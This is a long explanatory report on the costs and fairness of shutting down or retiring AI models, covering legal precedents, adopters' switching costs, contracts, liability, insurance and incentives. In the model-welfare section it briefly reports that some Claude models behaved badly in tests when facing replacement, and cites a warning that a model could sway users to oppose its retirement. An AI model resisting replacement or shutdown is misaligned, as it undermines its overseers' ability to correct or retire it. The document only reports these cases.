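On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. In late May, with the well still leaking, the US Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped 33 rigs. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supply such rigs, and several other companies sued.

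A federal judge, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium on 22 June in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*. He found that the department had not explained why the failure of one rig made all the others an immediate danger, or why it had set the threshold at 500 feet. He also criticised a summary that wrongly implied that outside engineers had endorsed the six-month halt.

The 737 MAX grounding suggests that systems can be treated as a group if they share the faulty part. Every unmodified copy of M has exactly the same weights, so a flaw in one is in all of them. Halting them all would resemble the grounding, at least for uses in which the flaw matters. An order to stop every leading model because one company's agents had attacked Hugging Face would resemble the drilling moratorium, which covered rigs that belonged to different companies and differed in equipment and crew.

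The ruling did not get the rigs working again. Salazar announced at once that he would issue a new order. The one he issued on 12 July gave a longer justification and defined the halt by type of equipment instead of depth. He now put more weight on an argument he could have made better the first time, that the ships and equipment for fighting a spill were busy at the leaking well, so nobody would have been free to deal with a second one. He lifted the suspension in October, seven weeks early. But the department didn't approve a new well of the kind it had halted until the end of February 2011, eight months after the companies had won in court. By then several rigs had left for work abroad, some of them in Africa.

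### Stopping too late and stopping too much

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA mistakenly let the aircraft fly while it waited for a fix, although its own analysis predicted more deaths. Interior made the opposite mistake and stopped everything at once, without first working out which rigs were dangerous. Officials tend to be too cautious because people blame them for disasters they think could have been prevented, but seldom for a supply company that went bankrupt because an official was too careful. A developer has the opposite bias, because it loses revenue if it stops a model, while strangers suffer much of the harm if it doesn't. In June, the government barred every foreigner in the world with an order that lost it little, and Anthropic, which stood to lose revenue, resisted.

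A developer can stop a model by mistake or stop it too late, and which error matters more depends on whether anyone can undo it. A developer that hosts the model can correct a mistaken stop by switching the model back on, though customers don't recover the working days they lost. A late stop lets misuse continue, but it doesn't give anyone else the weights. For most hosted models, the two errors are therefore similar in how far they can be undone, and a short suspension on incomplete evidence is easier to justify than a long one.

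If the developer is about to publish the weights, stopping too late is much worse, because no later decision can recover the copies. Stopping too early does relatively little harm, since no adopter depends on the model yet. Buytaert would still require clear evidence of catastrophic harm before a government blocked a release. That is a sensible standard for a permanent ban, but the evidence may not exist until people have used the model for months. A government could delay publication for a few weeks on weaker evidence, then have to meet his standard to extend the delay. The delay should expire automatically, since officials who don't suffer from it will be tempted to renew it.

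The government should need stronger evidence to order people to stop using M after it has been published than before. The hospital group would obey the order, but the people most likely to misuse M would not, so adopters would lose their system and the public would gain little protection. The exception is a flaw that hurts the adopter's own patients or customers, like the triage system that ranks women with chest pain too low. Stopping one copy of such a system protects people even if thousands of others keep running.

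### Adopters' claims on the developer

Most shutdowns are commercial decisions made without government involvement, such as retiring an old model. Do adopters who built on the model have a claim to continued access that the developer should respect?

Legion LegalTech, which builds litigation software, made a claim of this kind against the US government. It sued on 23 June over the order that had ended its access to Fable 5, The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that the complaint asserted a "contractual right and license" to use the model, which it called integral to Legion's platform. Legion dropped the suit when access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes, so no judge ruled on the claim.

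American law sometimes protects people who rely on what a government agency does. In 2020 the Supreme Court set aside the termination of a programme that let certain young migrants stay in the country, partly because the responsible department had not considered how much people depended on it. The department could still have ended the programme if it had properly considered that reliance. Companies have no general duty to consider reliance, and owe their customers mainly what the contract promises.

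The moral argument for adopters is that the developer encouraged them to build on the model and profited when they did. The developer also controls the retirement date, so it would bear some responsibility for what happens on that date under Buytaert's principle that responsibility follows control. The argument is strongest when the adopter has no good substitute or would have to repeat a safety assessment to replace the model.

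On the other side, adopters knew or could have known that hosted models don't last, and Anthropic publishes retirement dates. A right to permanent access would make every release an open-ended expense. Developers would then release fewer models or charge more for them, and other customers would pay for those who didn't want to switch models.

Adopters who rely on a model have a good claim to an orderly exit, but a much weaker claim to keep the model. How long the exit should take depends on what the developer led them to expect. Sixty days is plenty for a firm that uses M to draft marketing emails, but may be too short for forty hospitals that have to test a replacement on real cases. A developer that advertised M to hospitals should have planned for this. It could keep an old version running for a fee, as software companies often do. A developer can also reverse a shutdown. OpenAI removed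 GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. None of this should delay a shutdown for safety, though adopters' reliance is still a reason to help them move to another system.

### Could deletion wrong the model?

Some philosophers and at least one developer take seriously the idea that models may have interests of their own. In its 2025 commitments on retired models, Anthropic gave four reasons for caution about retiring them. Some users value a particular model, researchers can still learn from old ones, and in tests some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement. The fourth reason, which the company called the most speculative, was that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

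Besides keeping the weights, Anthropic promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and support for users attached to the model. Claude Opus 3 asked for somewhere to publish its reflections, and Anthropic set up a newsletter. These answers are weak evidence of real preferences, because training shapes how a model talks about itself.

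*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests for another reason, and that companies should prepare for it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case computation alone would not produce it in a language model. David Chalmers, a philosopher who thinks machine consciousness is possible in principle, estimated a less than one in ten chance that the language models of early 2023 were conscious.

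Even if a model had interests, it isn't obvious which event would harm it. Companies stop instances constantly. A company running M on a thousand servers at midday may need only three hundred at night, so it ends the other seven hundred processes, and nobody thinks of this as a loss. If the company has saved the text of a conversation, it can load that text into a new instance and continue. If ending an instance were like killing someone, ordinary use of AI would be a moral catastrophe. That is a reason to want strong evidence before accepting the idea, though it doesn't prove the idea false.

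Chalmers also considers whether a user is talking to the model, the process on a particular machine or something tied to the conversation, and he favours the last. On that view, a shutdown would do the most harm if it destroyed the saved text, and keeping the weights alone would not be enough. Derek Parfit, by contrast, argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's psychology, which more than one successor could carry on. If something similar holds for models, deleting one of two identical copies loses almost nothing.

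Destroying the last copy of a model is different, because nobody can run it again. Thomas Nagel argued in "Death" (1970) that death is bad because it deprives a person of the good things that continued life would have brought. Deleting the last copy could be bad for a model in the same way, if anything can be good for a model at all. Retiring the model but keeping its weights doesn't require anyone to answer that question first. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman propose storing enough information to reconstruct the most advanced AI systems later, in case we turn out to owe them something.

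Storage is cheap, so even a small chance that a model has interests is a fair reason to keep one copy when nothing weighs against it. That reason doesn't outweigh Häggström's exception for extremely dangerous models. It also shouldn't override a deletion order that protects patients whose records are in the weights, because the patients certainly have interests and the model may not.

The question hardly comes up for M, because too many people have its weights for anyone to destroy the last copy. Only models that have stayed on a few companies' servers could be wronged by having every copy destroyed.

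## What does a shutdown cost the people and organisations that adopted the system?

An adopter that loses a model has to replace it and keep its own work going in the meantime. Replacing the model takes roughly the same effort with or without warning. Warning does much more to reduce the interruption, because an adopter with enough time can finish the replacement before the old model stops.

### Replacing a hosted model

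OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5, o3 and several related models in its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for people who maintain such software, explains that a program that still requests GPT-5 after that date will get an error. Changing the model's name in the program often fixes this, but some settings also differ. For example, GPT-5 had a "minimal" setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, and its successors don't.

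The replacement model can also cost more to use. The model that OpenAI recommends in place of GPT-5 costs 60% more for input, the text a customer sends, and the same for output, the text the model returns. Customers of the cheaper GPT-5 mini would pay four times the old price for input and two and a half times for output. TecAdmin suggests that they try a smaller model first, which gives them one more model to test.

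Testing is necessary because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A person would ignore the marks, but a program that runs the answer directly would fail. These results are three years old and don't show how GPT-5 compares with its successors, but they are a good reason not to assume that a newer model will do every job better.

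Google sometimes redirects requests for a retired model to a newer one instead of returning an error. It planned to do this automatically for two older Gemini models from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's software keeps working, but the answers, speed and cost can change. This is convenient for a firm that drafts marketing emails, but a hospital would be safer with the error because staff would at least know that something had changed.

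An adopter that has fine-tuned a model hosted by OpenAI also loses the fine-tuned version, because OpenAI shuts it down on the same day as the original. The adopter usually still has its training examples and can use them to fine-tune the replacement, but it has to pay for the training and check the results again.

### Promises to customers and regulators

Many adopters sell products built on someone else's model. If the hypothetical model M is shut down, the software company that built a triage system on it may break its promise to keep the system available to forty hospitals day and night. Contracts often excuse failures caused by events outside the supplier's control. A sudden government order might qualify, but a retirement announced six months in advance probably wouldn't.

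Companies that use the model in regulated products may also need to have those products approved again. If replacing M counts as a substantial modification of the triage system, the company may have to repeat its accuracy tests, rewrite its technical documents and assess the whole system again. The hospitals might then wait months for permission to use the new model, even if a programmer could connect it in an afternoon.

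### The removal of Claude from US government work

Sometimes an adopter has to stop using a model that the developer is willing to keep supplying. In July 2025 Claude became the first leading AI model approved for classified US government networks, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon later asked Anthropic to drop contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic refused.

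On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. On 3 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, reports that the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products on 6 March, as soon as practical and within 180 days. That set the deadline at 2 September.

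Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered to supply the models at nominal cost during the transition, with help from the company's engineers, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei apologises for internal memo criticising Trump*. But several agencies stopped using them immediately. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, also ended the agreement that gave other agencies access. *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products*, a note to contractors from the law firm Taft, lists the health department, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the national laboratories among the organisations that had tried Claude or built it into their work.

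Contractors had to start preparing before they had received a binding order or knew what the government would require. National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised them to list every use of Anthropic's technology, including in their commercial work, and to plan how they would stop or isolate it.

Taft expected the Pentagon to make contractors certify that they weren't using Claude, and warned that they might have to disclose or undo its use in proposals, finished products and software. An ordinary retirement doesn't require anyone to disclose or undo past use. If Claude helped write a program, the program keeps running after the model is retired, and nobody has to work out which parts Claude wrote.

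Contractors also had to guess how far the ban extended. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military suppliers could not do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. A contractor that followed Hegseth's announcement may have removed Claude from work that the law didn't cover.

The courts did not settle the dispute before the deadline. In late August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's action under a different law by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the Pentagon could therefore go on removing Claude. By then, contractors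 that had obeyed promptly had already removed it.

The descriptions of these tasks in Taft and National Law Review are good evidence of where the costs arose, but neither source gives the amounts.

### Cursor's cut-off

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among AI models from several developers. SpaceX bought it in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final day. This gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most its contract with OpenAI allowed. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would obey its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts.

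Programmers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor could have kept some access by opening their own accounts with OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), this would have worked for chat and for agents that a programmer starts in the editor, but not for automatic code completion, agents running in the background or scheduled jobs. Users would also have paid OpenAI separately. Someone who only asked questions in chat could have switched in minutes, while a team with dozens of scheduled jobs would have had to rebuild them or choose another model.

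Cursor's users had plenty of other models available. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor, Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported. The 5% figure suggests that most users would hardly have noticed the change, although Truell had a reason to make the loss look small, and because the figure is an average, some teams could have used OpenAI's models for everything.

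The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the deal included OpenAI's most advanced model, Astra, and stronger protections covering how customers may use the models and their outputs.

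The threat alone caused problems. OpenAI had refused to supply new models under the old contract, so Cursor could not offer Astra that way in the meantime. Anyone who rebuilt their work to meet the November deadline did so unnecessarily. Those who waited then spent almost three weeks without knowing when their access might end. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, rightly points out that the notice never threatened to cut off access overnight, but planning for a shutdown takes time even if it never happens.

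### GPT-4o's users

Some people lose more than a tool when a system is shut down. OpenAI briefly removed GPT-4o without notice in August 2025, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this may still have been several hundred thousand people.

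In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first protest. About 13% described depending on the model for work, 27% described an emotional attachment to it, and some described both. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". Others described the model as a friend or companion.

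A larger study covers the period up to March 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag and used a language model to sort them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o:

- 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship;
- 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers;
- 28% argued that no other model was an adequate substitute;
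- 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together.

A post could count under two headings. Very few posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, and Wu takes this as a sign that users doubted that anything could replace it.

Both studies covered only people who had joined a protest, and Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts. Someone who moved happily to GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. The studies help explain what these users felt they had lost, but they can't show how many ChatGPT users felt the same way.

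The meaning of the distress is also disputed. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, mentions a Japanese user who cried all morning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest was grief over a broken attachment rather than a considered judgement of the new model's abilities. It also cites a researcher's warning that such attachment is a safety concern, because a model could influence its users to oppose its retirement. The distress can be real even if this is right. Users had practical complaints too, and OpenAI acknowledged that some paying users had needed more time to move creative work to another model.

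Lai describes research by Banks on the shutdown of Soulmate, a companion app. Some users compared the loss to a death, while others tried to recreate the same character on another service. GPT-4o's users could do this only in part. According to Wu, OpenAI never released a fixed version of the model as it was in its last months in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024, so even users who paid for API access could not get back exactly the model they knew.

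### What makes the cost larger or smaller

The length of notice varies widely, even at the same company.

| Shutdown | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | Restored within days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Retired |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | 76 days | Extended, then cancelled |
| Anthropic's products at the Pentagon | Up to 180 days | Removal continued after the September ruling |
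| GPT-5 and o3 in OpenAI's API | 183 days | Shutdown set for 11 December 2026 |

OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before retiring a generally available model from its API, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google publishes the earliest date it might retire a model, so its customers may get longer than they planned for. ChatGPT users got about a twelfth as much notice for GPT-4o as OpenAI gave companies using GPT-5 in their software. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets businesses and universities turn certain older models back on for a limited time.

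Notice helps most when the adopter knows where it uses the model and can replace it easily. Forrester's *Total Recall*, the research firm's advice to businesses after the June suspension, recommends adding software that can send the same request to different developers' models, and asking suppliers whether they have tested their own fallbacks.

An adopter with its own copy of the weights can keep using the system after the developer retires it. The hospital group could run M in its basement for years, although it would have to maintain the machines and might get no more corrections from the developer. Having a copy helps much less when the adopter itself is ordered to stop using the system. The Pentagon's March order would still have required staff to remove Claude even if it had been running on the Pentagon's own computers.

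The cost also rises when many adopters depend on the same model. If only one insurer loses M, it can hire temporary staff or switch to another developer's model. If fifty insurers lose M on the same evening, they compete for the same staff, and the other developer may not have enough processors to serve them all. A company's backup supplier might also use M.

### When a stop can injure people

Hospitals have some experience of losing their computers without warning. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff et al., 2023) examines two emergency departments in San Diego whose own computers still worked while a cyberattack disrupted other hospitals nearby. Compared with the four weeks before the attack, the typical wait at the two departments rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor rose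 from 158 to 360. Ransomware can disable far more than one AI model, so a hospital that lost only its triage system should cope better than one hit by ransomware. But if M ran the triage systems at every hospital in a city, shutting it down would leave no neighbour in a good position to take extra patients.

A dangerous system can still be safer than the fallback, at least for a few days. Suppose the forty hospitals see 8,000 patients a day, and their flawed triage system makes eight errors a day that put a patient at serious risk. Nurses haven't used the paper forms for years and would make 20 such errors a day at first, falling to six after two weeks' practice. Switching the system off everywhere at once would therefore add 12 serious errors a day at first.

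If the hospitals know that the flaw affects only women with chest pain, they could assess these patients by hand and keep using the system for everyone else while nurses practise. That would be better than stopping completely or continuing to use the system for everyone. If nobody knows whom the flaw affects, the hospitals can't separate patients this way, and the case for stopping completely is stronger. The EU's duty to suspend a risky system doesn't mention how dangerous the fallback is, so hospitals need to compare the risks of the system and the fallback before an emergency.

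Practice won't be enough for a hospital that cut triage staff because of the software. As Frimpong warns, the hospital may be short of skilled people, and it would have to hire staff before it could train them.

For a utility, the danger of a shutdown depends on what the model does. An electricity company that uses M to forecast demand can return to an older forecasting method and keep more power stations on standby, which costs money but needn't cause a blackout. An agent that opens and closes valves in a water network is more dangerous to interrupt, because it might stop with one valve open and the next still closed. The program that operates the valves therefore needs a safe setting it can return to without instructions from the model.

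### Six months' notice or two hours

Suppose an insurer uses the hosted version of M to extract the main facts from claims, and M's developer decides to shut it down. The following assumptions are invented, except for the token prices, which are OpenAI's for GPT-5 and its recommended replacement:

- The insurer receives 1,000 claims on each of 250 working days a year. Each claim uses 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output.
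- Engineers need 200 hours, at $100 an hour, to rewrite the instructions and settings. New fine-tuning costs $10,000.
- Clerks need 200 hours, at $40 an hour, to test the replacement on old claims.
- With six months' notice, the insurer finishes all this before M stops.
- With two hours' notice, the work takes 15 working days after the shutdown, and the insurer pays its staff half as much again for the extra hours.
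- During those 15 days clerks process 400 claims a day by hand, at five an hour. The other 600 are late, and the insurer has promised customers $10 for each late claim.

| Cost | Six months' notice | Two hours' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting instructions and settings | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| New fine-tuning | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Testing | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Higher token prices in the first year | $1,000 | $1,000 |
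| Processing claims by hand | $0 | $72,000 |
| Payments for 9,000 late claims | $0 | $90,000 |
| Total | $39,000 | $215,000 |

The abrupt stop costs about five and a half times as much. Nearly all the difference comes from the interruption, which costs $10,800 per working day. Token prices hardly matter in this example, because processing a claim costs 1.5 cents with the new model and slightly over one cent with the old one. They would matter more to a company that processed millions of documents a day with little human labour.

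The insurer could prepare a fallback. It would spend $38,000 on the same rewriting, fine-tuning and testing, then $16,000 a year on two repeat tests. If it could then switch within one working day, an abrupt stop would cost about $12,000 instead of $215,000. After the initial work, the fallback is worth its yearly cost if the chance of such a stop is above roughly 8% a year. An insurer that thinks the chance is 3% would save money on average by not preparing. Its calculation would include the $10 it pays for each late claim, but not the losses of a customer waiting for money to repair a roof.

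## Who pays for a shutdown, and who should?

The insurer in the last example lost $215,000 because of a decision it had no part in. Under the terms developers usually offer, it would bear almost all of that loss.

### What the contracts provide

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let it suspend any part of its service when it reasonably believes that the law prohibits supplying it. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and restore access, but accepts "no liability" for any loss the suspension causes. The same clause applies if a supplier cuts Anthropic off. It also covers a reason unrelated to safety, a material increase in the cost of providing the service.

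For most other claims, Anthropic owes at most the fees that the customer paid in the previous 12 months. At the prices in the example, the insurer pays about $2,800 a year to use the model, so the limit is 1.3% of what the abrupt stop costs it. Anthropic also excludes lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, which would rule out much of the insurer's claim before the limit applied.

OpenAI's standard business agreement of May 2025, since replaced, had a similar 12-month limit, which did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Fees were non-refundable, with a few exceptions, and customers could not cancel a minimum spending commitment. If the agreement ended, any unpaid part of that commitment became due immediately, unless the customer had ended it "for cause". If an update materially reduced what the service did, a customer had five business days to decide whether to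 leave, but it is unclear whether leaving for that reason counted as cause. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a version dated January 2026 that still makes fees non-refundable and excludes indirect losses.

Large buyers can get better terms. In the agreement for US federal agencies, approved in April 2026, OpenAI promises a proportionate refund of unused fees if it discontinues a service the agency has contracted for. The agreement also leaves out the clause that makes unpaid commitments fall due, and it allows a suspension to last only as long as reasonably necessary. But a suspension may not count as a discontinuation, so an agency might get no refund for an 18-day stop like the one in June.

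Some customers pay in advance. Under OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms*, prepaid credits normally expire after a year and are non-refundable except where the law requires a refund. Cloud companies offer another kind of credit, a discount on the bill when a service fails too often. Under Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, these credits are the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" if Google misses the promised service level. Even a credit for a whole month's bill would give the insurer less than $300. Such agreements also often exclude failures outside the supplier's control.

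Consumers have little contractual protection either. Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* says payments are non-refundable except where its consumer terms or the law provide otherwise. But the amounts are small, since eighteen days of a $20 monthly plan are worth $12, and subscribers could still use Anthropic's other models in June.

A customer has more protection if a model infringes copyright than if it is dangerous. Anthropic will defend paying customers against certain intellectual-property claims, and the 12-month limit does not apply. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to refund prepaid fees for unused services if an infringement claim forced it to end the agreement. Neither company's terms contain a similar promise for a safety recall.

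Users of open weights usually have no claim against the developer. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, supplies the work "as is" and excludes liability for losses including "work stoppage". DeepSeek's MIT licence has a shorter disclaimer to the same effect. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence also makes the user cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over how the user has used the model. All three exclude liability only as far as the law allows.

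### What European law adds

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that people use over a network. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and no contract can exclude the manufacturer's liability.

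The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data. It excludes property and data that people use only for work. Only natural persons can claim, so the insurer could not. A freelance translator who lost two weeks' work could not claim either, because the directive does not count purely financial loss as damage. National contract or negligence law may still help, but the adopter then has to get past the contract's exclusions or prove fault.

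American law makes a similar distinction. In a 1986 case about faulty ship turbines, the Supreme Court held that when a product damages only itself, a commercial buyer must generally rely on its contract to recover losses, including profits lost because of repairs.

If the faulty triage system injures a woman with chest pain, she is in a better position than the hospital because she can claim against the software company that built it, and perhaps against the developer of M if M was a defective component. The directive therefore makes it more expensive to leave a dangerous system running, but adopters still bear the cost of switching it off. Stopping a system could also lead to a claim. If an agent halts with a valve open and floods a house, the owner could argue that the system was defective because it had no safe way to stop.

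A court deciding whether a product is defective may take a recall into account, though a recall alone does not create a presumption of defect. A cautious lawyer may still advise a developer to call a recall an "update".

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, gives consumers a separate right to a free and timely remedy when a company recalls a dangerous product. The company must normally let them choose between at least two of three options, which are repair, replacement and a refund of at least the price paid. If the company doesn't finish the repair or replacement in a reasonable time, the consumer can insist on a refund.

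Suppose a parent buys an €80 talking toy that uses M, and the manufacturer recalls the toy because it gives dangerous advice. The manufacturer might repair it with a software update, replace it or refund the €80. If the toy instead stops talking because M's developer has retired M, this is not a safety recall, and the parent has to rely on ordinary consumer law. The regulation defines a product as an "item" without saying whether software sold on its own is one. Even if it is, someone who downloaded a file for free would have no payment to be refunded.

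### What insurance covers

A standard American liability policy excludes the cost of recalling the insured company's own products. Separate recall insurance exists, but it was developed for food, car parts and other physical goods, and pays for things such as sending notices and transporting and destroying the products. An AI developer would need a policy that also covered running an older model, helping customers switch, and compensating them.

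An adopter's insurance may not cover its losses from a shutdown. Ordinary business-interruption insurance generally requires physical damage, which a shutdown does not cause. Cyber insurance can cover an outage at a supplier, but usually only after a waiting period of several hours, and only if the cause was an attack or an unplanned failure, which excludes a developer deliberately stopping its service to obey an order. Many policies also exclude losses from government action.

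Insurance made for AI mostly covers bad performance. The reinsurer Munich Re has for some years insured companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised, and the Canadian firm Armilla began selling a similar policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. If a government shuts down a model that was working well, this kind of insurance may not cover the loss. The body that drafts standard American policies introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so some companies may now have less cover. Most commercial policy wordings are private, and a large adopter could negotiate cover for an ordered shutdown, but it can't safely assume that its existing policy includes it.

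Aviation shows that insurers can cover such an event. They sell manufacturers "grounding liability" insurance, which pays airlines' claims for loss of use when an authority grounds a type of aircraft after an accident. Insurers can price it because they know how many aircraft there are, what each earns in a day, and roughly how often groundings happen. For AI models, they have very little data beyond the June suspension.

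### Cars, aircraft and telephone networks

US law requires a carmaker that finds a safety defect to tell the regulator and the owners, and to repair the car, replace it or refund its price less depreciation. The owner pays nothing, unless the first buyer bought the car more than 15 years before the recall. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because its Autosteer function did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. It sent most of them a free software update, which kept the function available and didn't require owners to visit a workshop. In April 2024 the regulator began investigating whether the repair was adequate, after crashes involving updated cars.

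This is an attractive model for hosted AI, since a developer can also install a fix for everybody at once. But it assumes that the maker can identify and repair every unit. Tesla could update its cars over the air, while M's developer can't reach the copy in the hospital's basement, let alone M-Legal. The law also covers only the repair, not the days an owner goes without a car. When a recall prevents dealers from selling new cars in stock, though, the manufacturer owes them at least 1% of the price per month. An AI law could also set a fixed rate for lost time, so that nobody has to prove their losses, but 1% of the insurer's $2,800 would be only $28 a month.

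Boeing's payments were much larger. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, 59 airlines were operating 387 of the aircraft. Southwest estimated that the grounding reduced its operating profit that year by $828 million. By January 2020 Boeing expected to spend $8.3 billion compensating customers, partly through lower prices and other concessions. In January 2021 Boeing reached a settlement with the Justice Department in a criminal case. The settlement included $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, which Boeing had already set aside.

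The airlines did well because each was a valuable customer to Boeing, had more aircraft on order, and could calculate its losses in detail. A large bank might have similar influence over an AI developer, but the insurer would not. Boeing had also sold each aircraft for tens of millions of dollars, so it had revenue to pay from. The insurer's model costs it a little over one cent per claim, while the clerks who replace it cost $8 per claim. A developer that earns so little per claim can't easily promise to cover the difference.

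The US government paid when it wanted Huawei and ZTE equipment removed from American telephone networks. A 2020 law set up a programme to reimburse carriers with up to ten million customers for removing, replacing and destroying the equipment. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the Federal Communications Commission calculated that the approved work would cost about $4.98 billion. At first, the commission could promise the smaller carriers only about 39.5% of their costs. Some left the equipment running while they waited for the rest. In December 2024, Congress let the commission borrow another $3.08 billion.

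This precedent is the closest to the hospital's situation, because the carriers owned the equipment and had to find a substitute before switching it off. It also shows that a half-funded programme can prolong the danger it is meant to end. The comparison is limited, though, because the commission could ask carriers for an inventory and proof that they had destroyed each antenna, while someone who claims money for deleting M can delete one copy, collect the payment and keep another.

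### How payment changes the decision to stop

Shutting down a system is worthwhile when the expected harm avoided exceeds the total cost. In symbols, pH > C, where H is the size of the harm, p is the probability that it happens if the system keeps running, and C is what the shutdown costs everyone. If a smaller measure would avoid the same harm, it should be tried first.

A developer that considers only its own interests shuts the system down when the expected harm to itself exceeds its own cost. If it would bear a fraction s of the harm and an amount c of the total shutdown cost C, it shuts down when spH > c, or pH > c/s. This matches the right decision only when s = c/C, meaning the developer's share of the harm equals its share of the cost.

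Suppose 100 adopters like the insurer use the hosted version of M. An abrupt stop costs them $215,000 each, or $21.5 million together, and costs the developer $1.5 million in repairs and lost sales, for a total of $23 million. The table compares what happens if adopters bear their own losses, the developer reimburses them in full, or a shared fund reimburses 80%. In the last case, most of the 80% comes from contributions that developers have already paid, but the developer that stops its model has to add 10% of the adopters' losses when it does so.

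| Rule | Developer's own cost of stopping | Expected harm at which it stops, if it bears 5% of the harm | The same, if it bears 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters pay | $1.5 million | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| Developer pays | $23 million | $460 million | $115 million |
| Shared fund | $3.65 million | $73 million | $18 million |

The developer ought to shut the model down when the expected harm from leaving it running reaches $23 million. If the developer bears 5% of that harm, today's contracts bring it closest to that threshold, and having to reimburse customers in full would make it tolerate a danger twenty times too large. If it bears 20%, today's contracts make it shut down too readily, at its customers' expense, and the fund brings it closest. The percentages are invented, but the direction of these effects does not depend on them. Making a developer pay for every shutdown is safe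 only if it also has to pay for nearly all the harm of not shutting down, but misuse of a model often harms people who will never trace it to one company.

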